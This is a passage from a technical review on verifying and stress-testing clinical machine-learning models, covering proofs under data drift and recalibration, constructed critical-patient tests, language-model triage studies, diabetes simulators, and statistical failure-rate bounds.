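Errors in data preparation can be much larger than rounding errors. A glucose level of 180 mg/dL is recorded as 10 mmol/L in many countries. If a model expects mg/dL and the hospital's software sends 10, the input is far outside any set of inputs that a proof would sensibly cover, so the proof is still true but doesn't apply to that patient.

Developers can include many data preparation steps in the verified network. Models often subtract the average from each measurement and divide by the standard deviation, which a linear layer can do. The proof then starts from the recorded value. If another hospital recalculates the average and standard deviation for its own patients, that layer changes and the developers need a new proof.

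Shrinking an image also changes which errors matter. Stuart and Duggirala's scans have one voxel for every 64 in the originals. If the software averages those 64 voxels, independent random noise falls to one-eighth of its original size, while a brightness shift is unchanged. Researchers proving properties of the small image should therefore give more attention to changes shared across voxels.

A proof needs to cover a wider range of inputs when a value is missing, because the software fills in a guess, and the instrument's accuracy does not limit the error in a guess. Suppose nobody has measured a patient's lactate, which can rise when circulation is poor, and the software fills in a typical value of 1.5 mmol/L. A proof that allows for a measurement error of 0.2 covers values from 1.3 to 1.7, but a patient in septic shock might have a level of 6.

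The verifier can instead let lactate take any plausible value, perhaps from 0.5 to 15. If the decision is the same for every value, staff can act without the test. If the verifier finds a value that would change the decision, they can order the test. When many results are missing, the verifier has to cover so many combinations of values that most decisions will fail the check.

### Retraining, recalibration and new thresholds

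A retrained network needs a new proof. Verifying a model with a few dozen inputs often takes only seconds, so developers can rerun the verifier before every release. When verification takes days of computing, they may have to choose between updating the network often and keeping its proof current.

A proof about one version of a network can sometimes be reused after the network is updated. Murray mentions differential verification, which bounds the difference between two versions' outputs over a set of inputs. If the old version's score is at most 0.08 over that set and the two versions' scores differ by at most 0.01, the new version's score is at most 0.09, still below a threshold of 0.1.

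Recalibration usually adjusts a network's final probability without changing the network itself. Suppose a verifier has proved that z, the value that enters the sigmoid, is at most −2.5 for every possible reading of a patient. The predicted risk is then at most 7.6%, below the 10% threshold. A hospital where the disease is more common might recalibrate the model by adding 0.5 to z. The upper bound on z then becomes −2, or a risk of 11.9%, so the proof no longer guarantees that the patient's predicted risk is below the threshold.

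The hospital can find this out with simple arithmetic if the developers saved the limit of −2.5. If they recorded only that the property was true, the hospital has to run the verifier again. Saved limits also show immediately which proofs still hold at a new threshold.

### Patients who differ from the training data

*A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* (Winkler, Zsidai and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example of drift, a mismatch between the training data and the patients a model later sees. Developers train a model to predict infection after knee replacement at a private hospital whose patients are young and mostly healthy. A public hospital then uses it for patients with several other diseases, and the model recommends the wrong treatment. According to the guide, researchers have published several real models for predicting infection after knee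 replacement, but most have not been tested on patients from other institutions.

Some patients will fall outside the verified input set. Software can compare each measurement with its verified range and refer the patient to a clinician if any value lies outside. The vancomycin system would need to refer patients once their white cell count returns to normal. A range check won't detect unusual combinations of individually normal values, but the proof still applies to them if it covers every combination within the ranges.

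Winkler and colleagues also describe a knee scan distorted by metal implants from earlier surgery. They recommend that a model detect that such an image is abnormal and alert a person. However, staff start to ignore alerts when there are too many.

Drift can also make a decision wrong for patients who are still inside the input set. Suppose a disease affects 20% of patients in the training data but only 5% at a new hospital, while its signs stay the same. A patient with a predicted risk of 30% now has a true risk of about 8%. If the alarm threshold is 10%, the model raises an alarm when it should not, and a proof may guarantee that measurement error will never prevent that alarm. Only records of patient outcomes can reveal this problem, so the hospital has to keep checking calibration after deployment.

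### Wrong labels and wrong properties

Robustness tests on images usually start from examples counted as correctly classified because the network's output matches the dataset label. If a doctor mislabelled a melanoma as a harmless mole and the network repeats the mistake, a successful proof guarantees the wrong diagnosis for every similar image the proof covers. The verifier cannot detect the error because the label is part of its input.

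Robustness results that start from correctly classified examples also leave out the network's known errors. DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam's networks misclassified about 17% of the chest images and 29% to 31% of the skin images, so their robustness results don't apply to those images. Monotonicity and dose limits avoid the labelling problem because they don't depend on any patient's diagnosis.

A proof may cover the wrong property. Winkler and colleagues distinguish what designers want a system to do, what they specify, and how the system behaves. Formal verification compares the behaviour with the specification, but people have to judge whether the specification matches what they want. For example, designers might want a network to detect tears of the anterior cruciate ligament in the knee. If they specify only that an unusually bright ligament must trigger the alarm, the network could satisfy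 that property by labelling every tear of the posterior ligament as an anterior one.

Stuart and Duggirala's kidney study contains an error of this type. They describe a test that darkens the brightest voxels by up to 0.5%, 1% or 1.5%. At 0.5%, a voxel with an intensity of 200 should stay between 199 and 200, but the input set in their worked example lets it range from 0 to 1, which makes it almost black. The most severe test that finished blacked out every voxel above 128 and gave a fragility of 0.25. The calculation may be correct for that input set, but it does not measure the effect of slight darkening.

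A radiologist looking at a few random images from the set would probably have noticed the black areas at once. For laboratory data, developers can test the formula on patient records before running a verifier. This would catch rules that real patients' data violate, such as some of those in Bagheri and colleagues' glucose study.

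## Testing models on constructed rare and critical patients

A model can have high test accuracy and a valid proof of robustness and still give a dying patient a low risk score. Developers can look for this fault by constructing records of patients who are plainly in danger and checking whether their scores cross the threshold.

### Why held-out data contain few critical patients

Developers usually hold back 10% to 15% of their records for testing, and few of those come from patients in extreme states. In *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*, Pias, Afrose and colleagues (2025) tested models that use 48 hours of intensive-care data to predict whether a patient will die in hospital. Their main dataset, MIMIC-III, has 21,139 records, and 13.2% of the patients died. A 15% test set would contain about 3,170 patients, including about 420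 who died. If ten of the 3,170 had severe hypothermia and the model's predictions for all ten were wrong, its accuracy would fall by only 0.3 percentage points.

The training data have the same gap. Most values of each vital sign lie near the middle of its range, so a model has few examples from which to learn that a body temperature of 33 °C is dangerous. Pias and colleagues tried generating extra records that resembled those of patients who died, and giving those patients more weight in training. Neither helped much, because both methods depend on the few deaths already in the data.

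### Three ways to build a test patient

Each method starts from a real record, called a seed. The intensive-care seeds were patients who had survived with healthy vital signs.

The simplest method changes one vital sign and keeps the rest of the record fixed. Pias and colleagues covered the vital sign's full range in the dataset in steps of 1 and generated 48 hourly readings around each value. Plotting the predicted risk against the vital sign then shows where the model responds. For most vital signs, the curve should be U-shaped.

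Many illnesses disturb several vital signs, so the researchers also changed two or more together. In one test, they set systolic and diastolic blood pressure, glucose, breathing rate, heart rate and temperature all to critical levels.

The third method follows the model's gradient. A program calculates how a small change to each value would affect the model's prediction error, given that the seed patient survived. It then moves the record a small step in the direction that raises the error fastest, and repeats. The healthy record gradually approaches the model's decision boundary, producing a patient who deteriorates over the 48 hours.

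This method saves the tester from choosing which values to change, but it can't reveal a vital sign that the model ignores. The gradient for that vital sign is zero, so the program never changes it.

| Change to the healthy record | Number of cases |
|---|---|
| Several vital signs | 126,950 |
| Two vital signs | 42,500 |
| One vital sign | 7,075 |
| Level of consciousness | 970 |
| Gradient method | 12 |
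| Total | 177,507 |

### What the mortality models missed

Pias and colleagues concentrated on three models: logistic regression, an LSTM (a network that reads the hours in sequence) and a channel-wise LSTM, which is 20 times as large and processes each vital sign separately before combining them. An alert required a predicted risk of at least 0.22. The models gave the expected alert in these shares of the critical cases:

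| Test | Logistic regression | LSTM | Channel-wise LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| One critical vital sign | 37.7% | 37.8% | 22.4% |
| Several critical vital signs | 6.2% | 45.7% | 69.3% |
| One vital sign getting worse | 2 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| Three vital signs getting worse | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The paper's headline figure is that the models failed to recognise 66% of the injuries in the constructed cases.

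For severe hypothermia, below 34 °C, the channel-wise LSTM predicted a risk of only 0.01 to 0.08. Its average predicted risk for very fast breathing was 0.05, and its prediction hardly changed with glucose or oxygen saturation. Logistic regression could detect danger at no more than one end of each vital sign's range, because its predicted risk can only rise or only fall as the vital sign increases. When all six vital signs were critically high, it predicted a lower risk than for the healthy seed in every case.

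The LSTM's results in the last two rows may overstate its performance. The researchers used its own gradient to build those cases, and the average risk it predicted for the three patients with several worsening vital signs was 0.23, just over the threshold.

Another test varied the Glasgow Coma Scale, which scores eye opening, speech and movement and gives a lower total for a worse state. The channel-wise LSTM predicted a risk of 0.01 for a patient who opened their eyes and spoke normally but did not move. The predicted risk rose to 0.58 when the patient had some movement, which violates monotonicity. Logistic regression did better, giving every severe injury a risk of at least 0.3.

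A transformer, a more advanced type of network, responded to fast breathing, low temperature and high systolic blood pressure, but only weakly to low systolic blood pressure. It still missed very slow breathing and high temperature.

### Stability without responsiveness

A model that ignores a vital sign passes every stability test on it. If the score does not depend on glucose, no glucose error can change the decision, so a verifier can prove local robustness for errors of any size. The bound on the score's rate of change with glucose is zero, and monotonicity also holds, as it would for a glucose predictor that ignored insulin. Similarly, the channel-wise LSTM's decisions for the hypothermia cases were stable because even a dangerous temperature left the risk far below 0.22.

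The models lack what Pias and colleagues call responsiveness, meaning that a model's score reacts to substantial changes in the patient. Training a model so that its output changes slowly with its inputs improves robustness, but they warn that it may make the model even less responsive.

Developers can state responsiveness as a one-sided bound. For example, they could require a score of at least 0.22 for every record in which temperature stays below 34 °C for the last 24 hours and the other values are plausible. A single constructed patient who meets these conditions but scores below 0.22 would disprove the property. If testing finds no such patient, a verifier could try to prove that the property holds. Checking a property like this alongside each stability proof would expose a model that is stable only because it ignores the measurement.

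### Problems with the constructed cases

Two doctors reviewed 18 of the 177,507 cases. The researchers inferred the other labels from published reference ranges and counted patients whose vital signs stayed critical as deaths. A reference range shows that a value is abnormal, but not how likely the patient is to die. Intensive-care staff also treat abnormal values, so a patient with high glucose and no other problem may well have a risk of death below 22%, in which case a low score would be correct.

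More than 176,000 of the cases came from five seeds, so they show in detail how the models respond to variations on five patients, but little about how that response differs between patients.

Some combinations of values may not occur in real patients. Changing systolic and diastolic pressure independently can put the diastolic value above the systolic one, which is impossible. One coma-scale case describes a patient who converses normally but neither opens their eyes nor moves. The cases with several altered vital signs were also further from the training data than the ordinary test set was, with a measured distance of 33.4 compared with 12.4.

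The labels are even more doubtful in the study's cancer tests. A network predicting five-year breast cancer survival flagged patients whose predicted chance of survival was below 0.71. It flagged no cases when only tumour size changed, and 66.4% of cases with cancer in the lymph nodes. When the researchers changed the tumour grade in survivors' data to 3, a fast-growing type, it flagged only 7.4%. It flagged 90% of cases that combined a very advanced tumour, extensive lymph-node involvement and the highest grade. Its average accuracy across the tests was 48.9%.

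Pias and colleagues labelled all the grade 3 cases as having low survival, but 81% of the patients with grade 3 tumours in their dataset survived (66,121 of 81,749). A calibrated model should therefore give the average grade 3 patient a survival probability of about 0.81, which is above the alert threshold. The tumour-size test included sizes up to 986 mm, and 95% of its cases were larger than 50 mm.

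The percentages of missed cases are therefore weak estimates of how often the models would fail in a hospital. The flat risk curves are stronger evidence, because they do not depend on the labels. A mortality model that predicts almost the same risk at every oxygen level has a serious gap, whatever the correct risk is at each level.

As one remedy, the researchers suggest applying simple medical rules first, so that patients in obvious danger never depend on the model's score. They note that such rules are hard to write for data that change over time.

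### Testing physicians with unsafe advice

Hospitals often rely on staff to catch a model's mistakes, and constructed patients can also test the staff. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 intensive-care physicians worked in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician saw six patients with sepsis and chose hourly doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure.

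A screen then showed doses that appeared to come from an AI system, and the physicians could revise their own. They also said whether they would stop the recommended doses if a machine were about to give them automatically. The researchers had actually written the recommendations. Each physician received four safe ones and two unsafe ones (extreme overdoses or underdoses).

The physicians stopped 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations and 29% of the 152 safe ones. They either stopped or sought a senior or second opinion on 92% of the unsafe recommendations, leaving about six that nobody stopped or questioned. The abstract compares this 92% with the 29% for safe recommendations, but the 29% leaves out requests for help. Physicians requested help after 36% of safe recommendations, so the comparable figure is at least 36%.

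In one unsafe case per physician, the nurse tried to change the physician's mind. Two junior physicians switched from stopping the unsafe dose to accepting it. The 19 physicians with eye-tracking data fixated on the AI screen 37% more often when the advice was unsafe. They looked no more often at the system's explanations, the chart or the monitor, so the explanations probably did little to help them catch the errors.

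Staff in real practice may catch fewer errors than the physicians in the study, because the study's unsafe doses were extreme, a third of its recommendations were unsafe, and the physicians had no time pressure. False alarms could also become a burden. If only one recommendation in 100 were unsafe and physicians stopped safe and unsafe recommendations at the same rates as in the study, about 97% of the recommendations they stopped would be safe.

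When a risk model misses a critical patient, no alarm sounds and staff have no recommendation to question, whereas they can see an unsafe dose on a screen.

### Written emergencies for language models

Pias and colleagues suggest that medical language models might recognise obviously critical patients before a risk model scores them. Several groups tested language models on written cases in 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested OpenAI's consumer health service the week it launched in January.

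They wrote 30 clinical scenarios, each in one version with symptoms and history only and another that added findings such as laboratory results. They then made 16 variants of each version by changing the patient's race and sex, adding a misleading remark such as a friend's reassurance, and adding an obstacle to getting care. This gave 960 responses. Three physicians set the correct level of urgency, and half of the 60 versions had a single correct answer:

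| Correct advice | Responses with that advice |
|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 35.2% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 93.0% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 76.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 48.4% |

In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies, the service recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, which was not urgent enough. All 64 responses came from two scenarios. An asthma attack accounted for 28 of the failures, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, accounted for the other five. In a separate test of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection, all 128 responses sent the patient to the emergency department. The 52% failure rate is therefore strong evidence of a problem with the asthma case but a poor estimate for emergencies in general.

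In the tests, the advice also changed when it should have stayed the same. For one patient with suicidal thoughts, a banner linking to a crisis line appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained no laboratory results. It appeared in none of the 16 when the message included normal results, although normal blood tests do not make suicidal thoughts less dangerous.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the 60 cases to six other models. On the four emergency cases, the models recommended care below the emergency level in 17% of responses to the original prompt, which required a letter from A to D. The rate was 50% when the researchers reworded the cases as a patient might and let the models answer in prose. It was 21% when they used the same rewording but required a letter.

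The prose answers counted as failures advised same-day care, which the scorers placed in the 24–48 hour category. Many told the patient to go to the emergency department if, for example, a glucose reading was high. The physician who reviewed a sample of answers also disagreed with the emergency label for the asthma case, where the patient could still speak in full sentences. As in the intensive-care study, the measured failure rate depends heavily on the labels.

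### Separating poor recognition from a badly placed threshold

A language model may send too few patients to the emergency department because it cannot recognise the emergencies or because it requires too high a probability before acting. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations by asking each model, in separate queries about the same cases, for the probability that the patient needed emergency care and for its recommendation.

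The models ranked the cases well. In the main analysis, they gave a randomly chosen emergency a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-emergency 95% to 99% of the time. GPT-5-mini, reportedly the model behind ChatGPT Health, caught about 50% more emergencies without more unnecessary referrals when the prompt stated that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral. These results are again based on the asthma and ketoacidosis cases. With a wider set of urgent cases, the ranking range fell to 88–94%, and the increase in emergencies caught was about 30%.

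At the same rate of unnecessary referrals, ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than a threshold on GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have caught, so a badly placed threshold does not explain every miss. Most models' probabilities were also poorly calibrated, so a threshold calculated from the cost formula could be wrong. Yamin and colleagues suggest that hospitals choose the threshold using local cases that clinicians have reviewed.

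Other tests found fewer missed emergencies. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, found that chatbots gave insufficiently urgent advice in 23 of 415 responses to psychiatric emergencies (5.5%). Of all 786 errors, 763 overstated the urgency. The chatbots reported high confidence in all 23 dangerous errors, so a referral band based on stated confidence would have caught none of them.

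Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, submitted 50 cases three times to each of six recent models. The cases included borderline conditions and misleading reassurance. The models sent 93% to 100% of emergencies to the emergency department, but 3.1% of all responses contained a dangerous error, such as unsafe advice on self-care. Depending on the model, 78% to 96% of cases received the same level of urgency all three times. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports that, on respiratory questions, three models gave insufficiently urgent advice in 8%, 16% and 22% of high-risk cases.

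Written cases usually supply all the important facts at once, whereas a nurse has to draw them out by asking questions. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) tested six models at five points in a conversation between nurse and patient, and found that additional evidence did not improve their triage. A model that does well on complete written cases may therefore misjudge a patient who mentions the decisive symptom late.

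## Simulated rare events and how they are combined with proofs

A constructed patient can show that a model has a fault, but not how often the fault would occur in practice. Estimating that frequency requires cases drawn at random from a realistic population. Dangerous events are rare in hospital records, and researchers cannot ethically provoke them in volunteers. Developers of insulin-dosing systems therefore generate them with patient simulators, which are programs that calculate how a patient's body responds to a treatment.

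### A simulator of type 1 diabetes

The standard simulator for artificial pancreas systems comes from the universities of Virginia and Padua. As Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues (2014) explain in *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator*, it divides the body into compartments, like the vancomycin model, and tracks how glucose and insulin move between them. Glucose has one compartment for the blood and another for tissues, such as muscle, that exchange glucose with it slowly. The amount in the blood, Gp, changes at the rate

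dGp/dt = EGP + Ra − Uii − E − k₁Gp + k₂Gt.

EGP is the glucose the body produces, and Ra is the glucose arriving from food. Uii is the constant amount the brain and red blood cells use, and E is the amount the kidneys remove. The last two terms are the exchange of glucose with the slower tissues, which hold the amount Gt. Insulin reduces production and increases the slower tissues' use of glucose. Other compartments represent the stomach, the gut and the insulin under the skin.

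A virtual patient is one set of values for the model's parameters, such as k₁ and insulin sensitivity. The simulator comes with 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children, whose parameters the researchers drew at random. A developer chooses a sensor, a pump and a meal schedule, and runs the dosing algorithm on these patients. According to *Diabetes Technology*, simulating one day takes less than two seconds. *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes* describes a similar simulator at Cambridge and lists rare hazards that such simulators can test, including sensor dropouts, large calibration errors and meals the user doesn't announce.

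In 2008, the FDA accepted the UVA/Padova simulator as a substitute for animal trials of certain insulin treatments. *In Silico Head-to-Head Comparison of Insulin Glargine 300 U/mL and Insulin Degludec* lists artificial pancreas systems, new forms of insulin and glucose sensors as examples. *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development* (Balmus, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a report from the simulator's developers that six dosing algorithms have since reached clinical practice. The FDA's acceptance covers only the stage before human trials. *Diabetes Technology* stresses that an algorithm may do well in simulation but badly in patients, and recommends using simulation to test extreme situations and rule out poor designs.

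### What the simulator omits

The first version underestimated hypoglycemia, according to *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system*. The 2013 version therefore made insulin act more strongly at low glucose levels and added glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose. In both versions, the same meal had the same effect at breakfast and at dinner. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* reports that a 2017 version made insulin sensitivity vary over the day.

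The simulator still had no model of exercise in 2022, according to *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients*, although a rival simulator built on data from 20 patients had one. A project listed by Breakthrough T1D, a diabetes research charity, aims to add pregnancy to the simulator. Balmus and colleagues point out that simulated trials in general leave out much of everyday use, such as missed treatment, dosing mistakes and other medicines.

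The virtual patients may also vary less than real ones, or in different ways. In 2008, the researchers had no reliable data on how the parameters vary among people with type 1 diabetes, so they used the variation found in adults without diabetes and changed only some of the averages. They adjusted the averages again to create the virtual children and adolescents.

For the 2013 version, Dalla Man and colleagues discarded virtual patients with implausible physiology, including any whose combination of parameters was more unusual than that of 95% of the population. This is reasonable for studying typical performance, but the excluded 5% may resemble real patients for whom a dosing algorithm fails. Simulating the remaining patients for longer cannot show how often the algorithm would fail for patients like those excluded.

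Bagheri and colleagues also lost unusual patients, in their case by removing them from the simulated data. They generated the data for their glucose predictor with Simglucose, a Python version of the simulator with 30 virtual patients. They removed ten patients, including five of the ten children, because their simulated glucose became negative. Negative glucose is impossible, but glucose has to pass through the hypoglycemic range before it becomes negative, so the removal also discarded examples of hypoglycemia. Only 0.11% of the remaining readings, roughly 250 of 230,000, were hypoglycemic.

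### Plain sampling and the 3/n rule

The simplest way to estimate a failure rate is to simulate n random cases and count the failures. Suppose there are none. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n.

After 3,000 cases without a failure, a developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most 0.001. With one failure in n cases, the bound is about 4.7 / n, and with two it is about 6.3 / n.

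This is a weak guarantee for a device in daily use. If each case is one day of insulin delivery, a rate of 0.001 allows ten failures a day among 10,000 users. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, the developer has to simulate 30,000 days without a failure.

The rule requires cases drawn at random from the population that will use the device, so it doesn't apply to the constructed records in the mortality study. It also applies to only one version of the model. If a developer finds a failure, corrects the model and reruns the same cases, the absence of failures proves little, because the correction may work only for those cases. The developer needs to test the new version on a new random sample.

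### Searching for failures

Plain sampling mostly simulates ordinary cases. A guided search instead uses each result to choose the next simulation. It needs a measure of how close each case came to failing. If glucose must stay below 270 mg/dL all day, for example, the measure can be 270 minus the day's highest value. A day that peaks at 240 scores 30, and one that peaks at 280 scores −10, which is a failure. An optimiser changes meal times and sizes to make the score as low as possible.

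Such a search can stop at the first failure or continue in order to map where failures occur. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) maps failures using a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the result of an untested case and estimates how uncertain the prediction is. The program then simulates cases where the prediction is uncertain or close to the boundary between success and failure. It also simulates some randomly chosen cases to look for separate failure regions elsewhere.

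A guided search oversamples dangerous cases, so the share of failures it finds is not an estimate of the failure rate. Finding no failures doesn't give a 3/n bound either, because that bound requires a random sample.

### A surrogate model for simulated meals

Fan, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference*, use a predictive model of this kind, called a surrogate, to sort whole regions of scenarios into safe and unsafe. Their method combines it with conformal prediction:

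1. Simulate random scenarios from a region and calculate how close each one came to failure.
2. Train the surrogate on half of the results.
3. Measure its errors on the other half and choose an allowance, d, large enough to cover 95% of new errors.
4. If the surrogate's lowest prediction in the region is still positive after subtracting d, call the region safe. If its highest prediction is negative after adding d, call it unsafe.
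5. Otherwise, split the region and repeat.

The researchers tested the method on a simulated adolescent in Simglucose who ate two to five meals a day. Each scenario specified the time and size of every meal, and the property set an upper limit on glucose. With two meals and a limit of 15, apparently in mmol/L (270 mg/dL), the method labelled 54.55% of the scenario space unsafe, while direct sampling gave 52.47%. With a limit of 17, the method labelled the whole space safe for every number of meals from two to five.

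Here, a region is "safe" if at least 95% of its scenarios meet the limit. For five meals, direct sampling found that 6.6% of the space was unsafe, more than the 5% the guarantee allows.

The small number of simulations may explain this. Fan and colleagues report ten per region for the diabetes tests. Half go to training, which leaves five for measuring the surrogate's errors. Their formula uses the error at position 0.95 × (5 + 1), rounded up to 6, but there are only five errors. The 95% guarantee needs at least 19 errors, or 38 simulations per region with the same split. With five, even the largest error guarantees only 5/6, or 83%. The two-meal result is evidence that a surrogate can approximately find the unsafe region, but the diabetes tests do not support the stated confidence level.

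Even a valid 95% guarantee would be too weak for rare events, since it allows failures on 18 days a year. The percentages also measure shares of the scenario space, where a tiny meal is as likely as a large one, rather than shares of patients' actual days.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling deliberately simulates too many dangerous cases and then corrects for it. Let p(x) be the probability of case x in practice and q(x) its probability in the simulations. Each case receives the weight

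w(x) = p(x) / q(x),

and the estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of the failed cases, divided by the total number of cases, N.

Suppose users forget to announce a large meal on 1% of days, and a developer simulates a forgotten meal on half of the days. Days with a forgotten meal get a weight of 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02, and the others get 0.99 / 0.5 = 1.98. If 1,000 simulated days produce 50 failures, all on days with a forgotten meal, the estimated rate is 50 × 0.02 / 1,000 = 0.001. Plain sampling would find about one failure in 1,000 days, which is too few for a reliable estimate.

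The method can give a badly wrong estimate if the developer has misjudged where failures occur. One failure on an ordinary day would add 1.98 / 1,000 to the estimate, tripling it. If the developer had simulated ordinary days only 1% of the time, each would have a weight of 99, and the estimate would depend on whether a failure happened to occur on one of those few days.

Dietrich and colleagues limit the weights by drawing a fixed share of cases, α, from the suspected failure region and the rest from the normal distribution. No weight can then exceed W = 1 / (1 − α). With a chance β of being wrong, the true failure rate is at most

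estimated rate + √(2V ln(2/β) / N) + 7W ln(2/β) / (3(N − 1)),

where V is the variance of the weighted results, counting each success as zero. If the search has located the failures well, V is small and the bound is close to the estimate.

The researchers tested this on driving and drone flight. In the driving test, a car had to brake behind another without hitting it. They calculated a set of supposedly safe speeds and distances by assuming braking at 8 m/s², then simulated weaker braking at 3 m/s². About 0.845% of the starting conditions in the set led to a collision, nearly all of them close to its edge. Running ten times as many simulations reduced the gap between the bound and the true rate to about a third of its original size with plain sampling, and to about a tenth with importance sampling.

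In the drone test, the true failure rate was about 0.0137. A million simulations gave an upper bound of 0.0143 with plain sampling and 0.0138 with importance sampling, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong. The improvement is small in absolute terms because failures were not rare, at about one flight in 73, so plain sampling already found thousands of them. The learned failure region also missed some failures, and the researchers drew only 15% of the cases from it because relying more heavily on an inaccurate region reduces the benefit.

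Importance sampling is useful when failures exist and a search can find them, but less so when a developer expects none. The first two terms of the bound are then zero, but at 95% confidence the third is about 8.6W / N, nearly three times the plain-sampling bound of 3/n even if W is close to 1.

### Adding a proof to the count

Walker and Lomuscio used proofs to tighten a test result, and the same reasoning applies to simulations. If a verifier has proved a property for every input in a set V, the network can violate it only outside V, so

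P(failure) = P(outside V) × P(failure, given outside V).

If 4% of patients are outside V, the developer can simulate only patients of that kind. With no failures in 3,000 of them, the 95% bound on their failure rate is 0.001, and the bound for all patients is

0.04 × 0.001 = 0.00004.

Plain sampling would need 3 / 0.00004 = 75,000 cases without a failure to reach the same bound. At two seconds per simulated day, 3,000 cases take 100 minutes and 75,000 take about 42 hours. The developer may still have to generate about 75,000 virtual patients to find 3,000 outside V, but checking whether a patient is in V takes far less computing than simulating one.

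The benefit depends almost entirely on how much of the population V covers:

| Patients outside V | Bound after 3,000 simulated cases without a failure | Cases needed with plain sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0005 | 6,000 |
| 26% | 0.00026 | About 11,500 |
| 4% | 0.00004 | 75,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.000001 | 3,000,000 |

Covering 96% of patients is difficult when a model has many inputs. Suppose V limits each of 30 measurements to a range that contains 99% of patients. If the measurements are independent, only 0.99³⁰, or 74%, of patients are within all 30 ranges, which gives the second row of the table. To cover 96%, each range would have to contain about 99.86% of patients. This widens the input set, which makes the property harder to prove. Clinical measurements are often correlated, which helps because patients with one extreme value tend to have others.

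For this method, a dose limit or a monotonicity property proved over broad ranges is more useful than robustness proofs for individual patients.

### What the combined bound assumes

The calculation treats the 4% as known, but a hospital would have to estimate it, for example by checking 1,000 patient records and finding 40 outside V. The 95% upper bound on the share is then about 5.2%, which raises the combined bound to about 0.00005. Each of the two estimates has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the confidence in their product is only 90%. The share can also change. If it rises from 4% to 12% after the model moves to another hospital, the combined bound triples, even if the simulations are still accurate.

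The second assumption is that the simulator matches real patients outside V. The simulator's developers had the least data about these unusual patients. Suppose 1% of them are in situations that the simulator cannot produce, such as hard exercise, and the network might fail in all of these situations. The bound becomes 0.04 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001), or about 0.00044, which is 11 times as high. Nearly all of this bound comes from the missing situations, so modelling exercise would reduce it much more than simulating another 100,000 days without exercise.

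The proof and the simulations must also refer to the same kind of failure. If the proof shows only that the dose never exceeds a limit, a patient in V can still become hypoglycemic on a dose below that limit, so the combined bound applies to excessive doses and not to hypoglycemia. A proof about the patient's drug level, like the one for vancomycin, covers the outcome itself, but it relies on a model of the body, and an error in that model could affect cases inside V as well.

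For a controller that acts repeatedly, a simulated day is covered only if every input that day is in V. With hundreds of decisions a day, far more than 4% of days may include an input outside V, even if only 4% of inputs are outside it. The developer therefore has to measure the share of days that stay inside V, and often has to simulate a day to find out whether it does.

A hospital can have the system refer patients outside V to a clinician instead of simulating them. This is safer when nobody trusts the simulator there, but with 4% of patients outside V, clinicians would have to review one case in 25.

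### From counterexamples to scenarios and back

A counterexample shows that a network can break a property, but not whether a patient would be harmed. A simulator can help answer that. Kushner and colleagues, for instance, found a real history of very low glucose for which their network predicted a higher level after more insulin. A developer could start a virtual patient from this history and let the controller choose the doses:

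- If the patient's glucose falls further, the fault is dangerous, and the developer can vary the history to see how widely it occurs.
- If a separate limit on insulin prevents the overdose, the fault matters less, although the developer should check that the limit works in similar cases.
- If the simulator cannot produce the history, as may happen with the zigzag counterexample from the same study, the input set may be too broad. The simulator may also be too narrow, so real records should settle the question.

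The developer can keep these cases as regression tests for every later version of the network. They should not count towards a 3/n bound, because the verifier did not sample them at random.

Developers can use simulated failures to write new properties in the same way. If several simulated overdoses follow a sensor dropout during a rapid fall in glucose, the developer can write a property that requires the network to recommend no insulin whenever glucose is low and falling and the latest reading is missing. A verifier then checks every combination of values that meets these conditions, including those the simulations did not cover.

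Dietrich and colleagues enclose the predicted failures in a polytope, a flat-sided shape that linear inequalities describe exactly. They use the polytope only for sampling, but many verifiers accept input sets in this form. After retraining the network, a developer could try to prove the property throughout the polytope. In the drone test, some failures were outside it, so the developer should enlarge it before attempting the proof.

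Simulation can also test the assumptions behind a proof. The driving test began with a set calculated from a simple model and counted the failures within that set under less favourable conditions. The vancomycin proof would also suit this kind of test. A simulator with several compartments, instead of the proof's one, could estimate how often the verified controller would exceed the limit.

### Assurance cases

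An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Developers divide its main claim into a tree of narrower claims, until a test, a proof or a document can support each one.

Bagheri and colleagues built one for an artificial pancreas. They divide the claim that the controller is safe and effective into two parts:

1. If the glucose predictions are accurate, the dosing algorithm is safe and effective.
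2. The network's glucose predictions are safe and effective.

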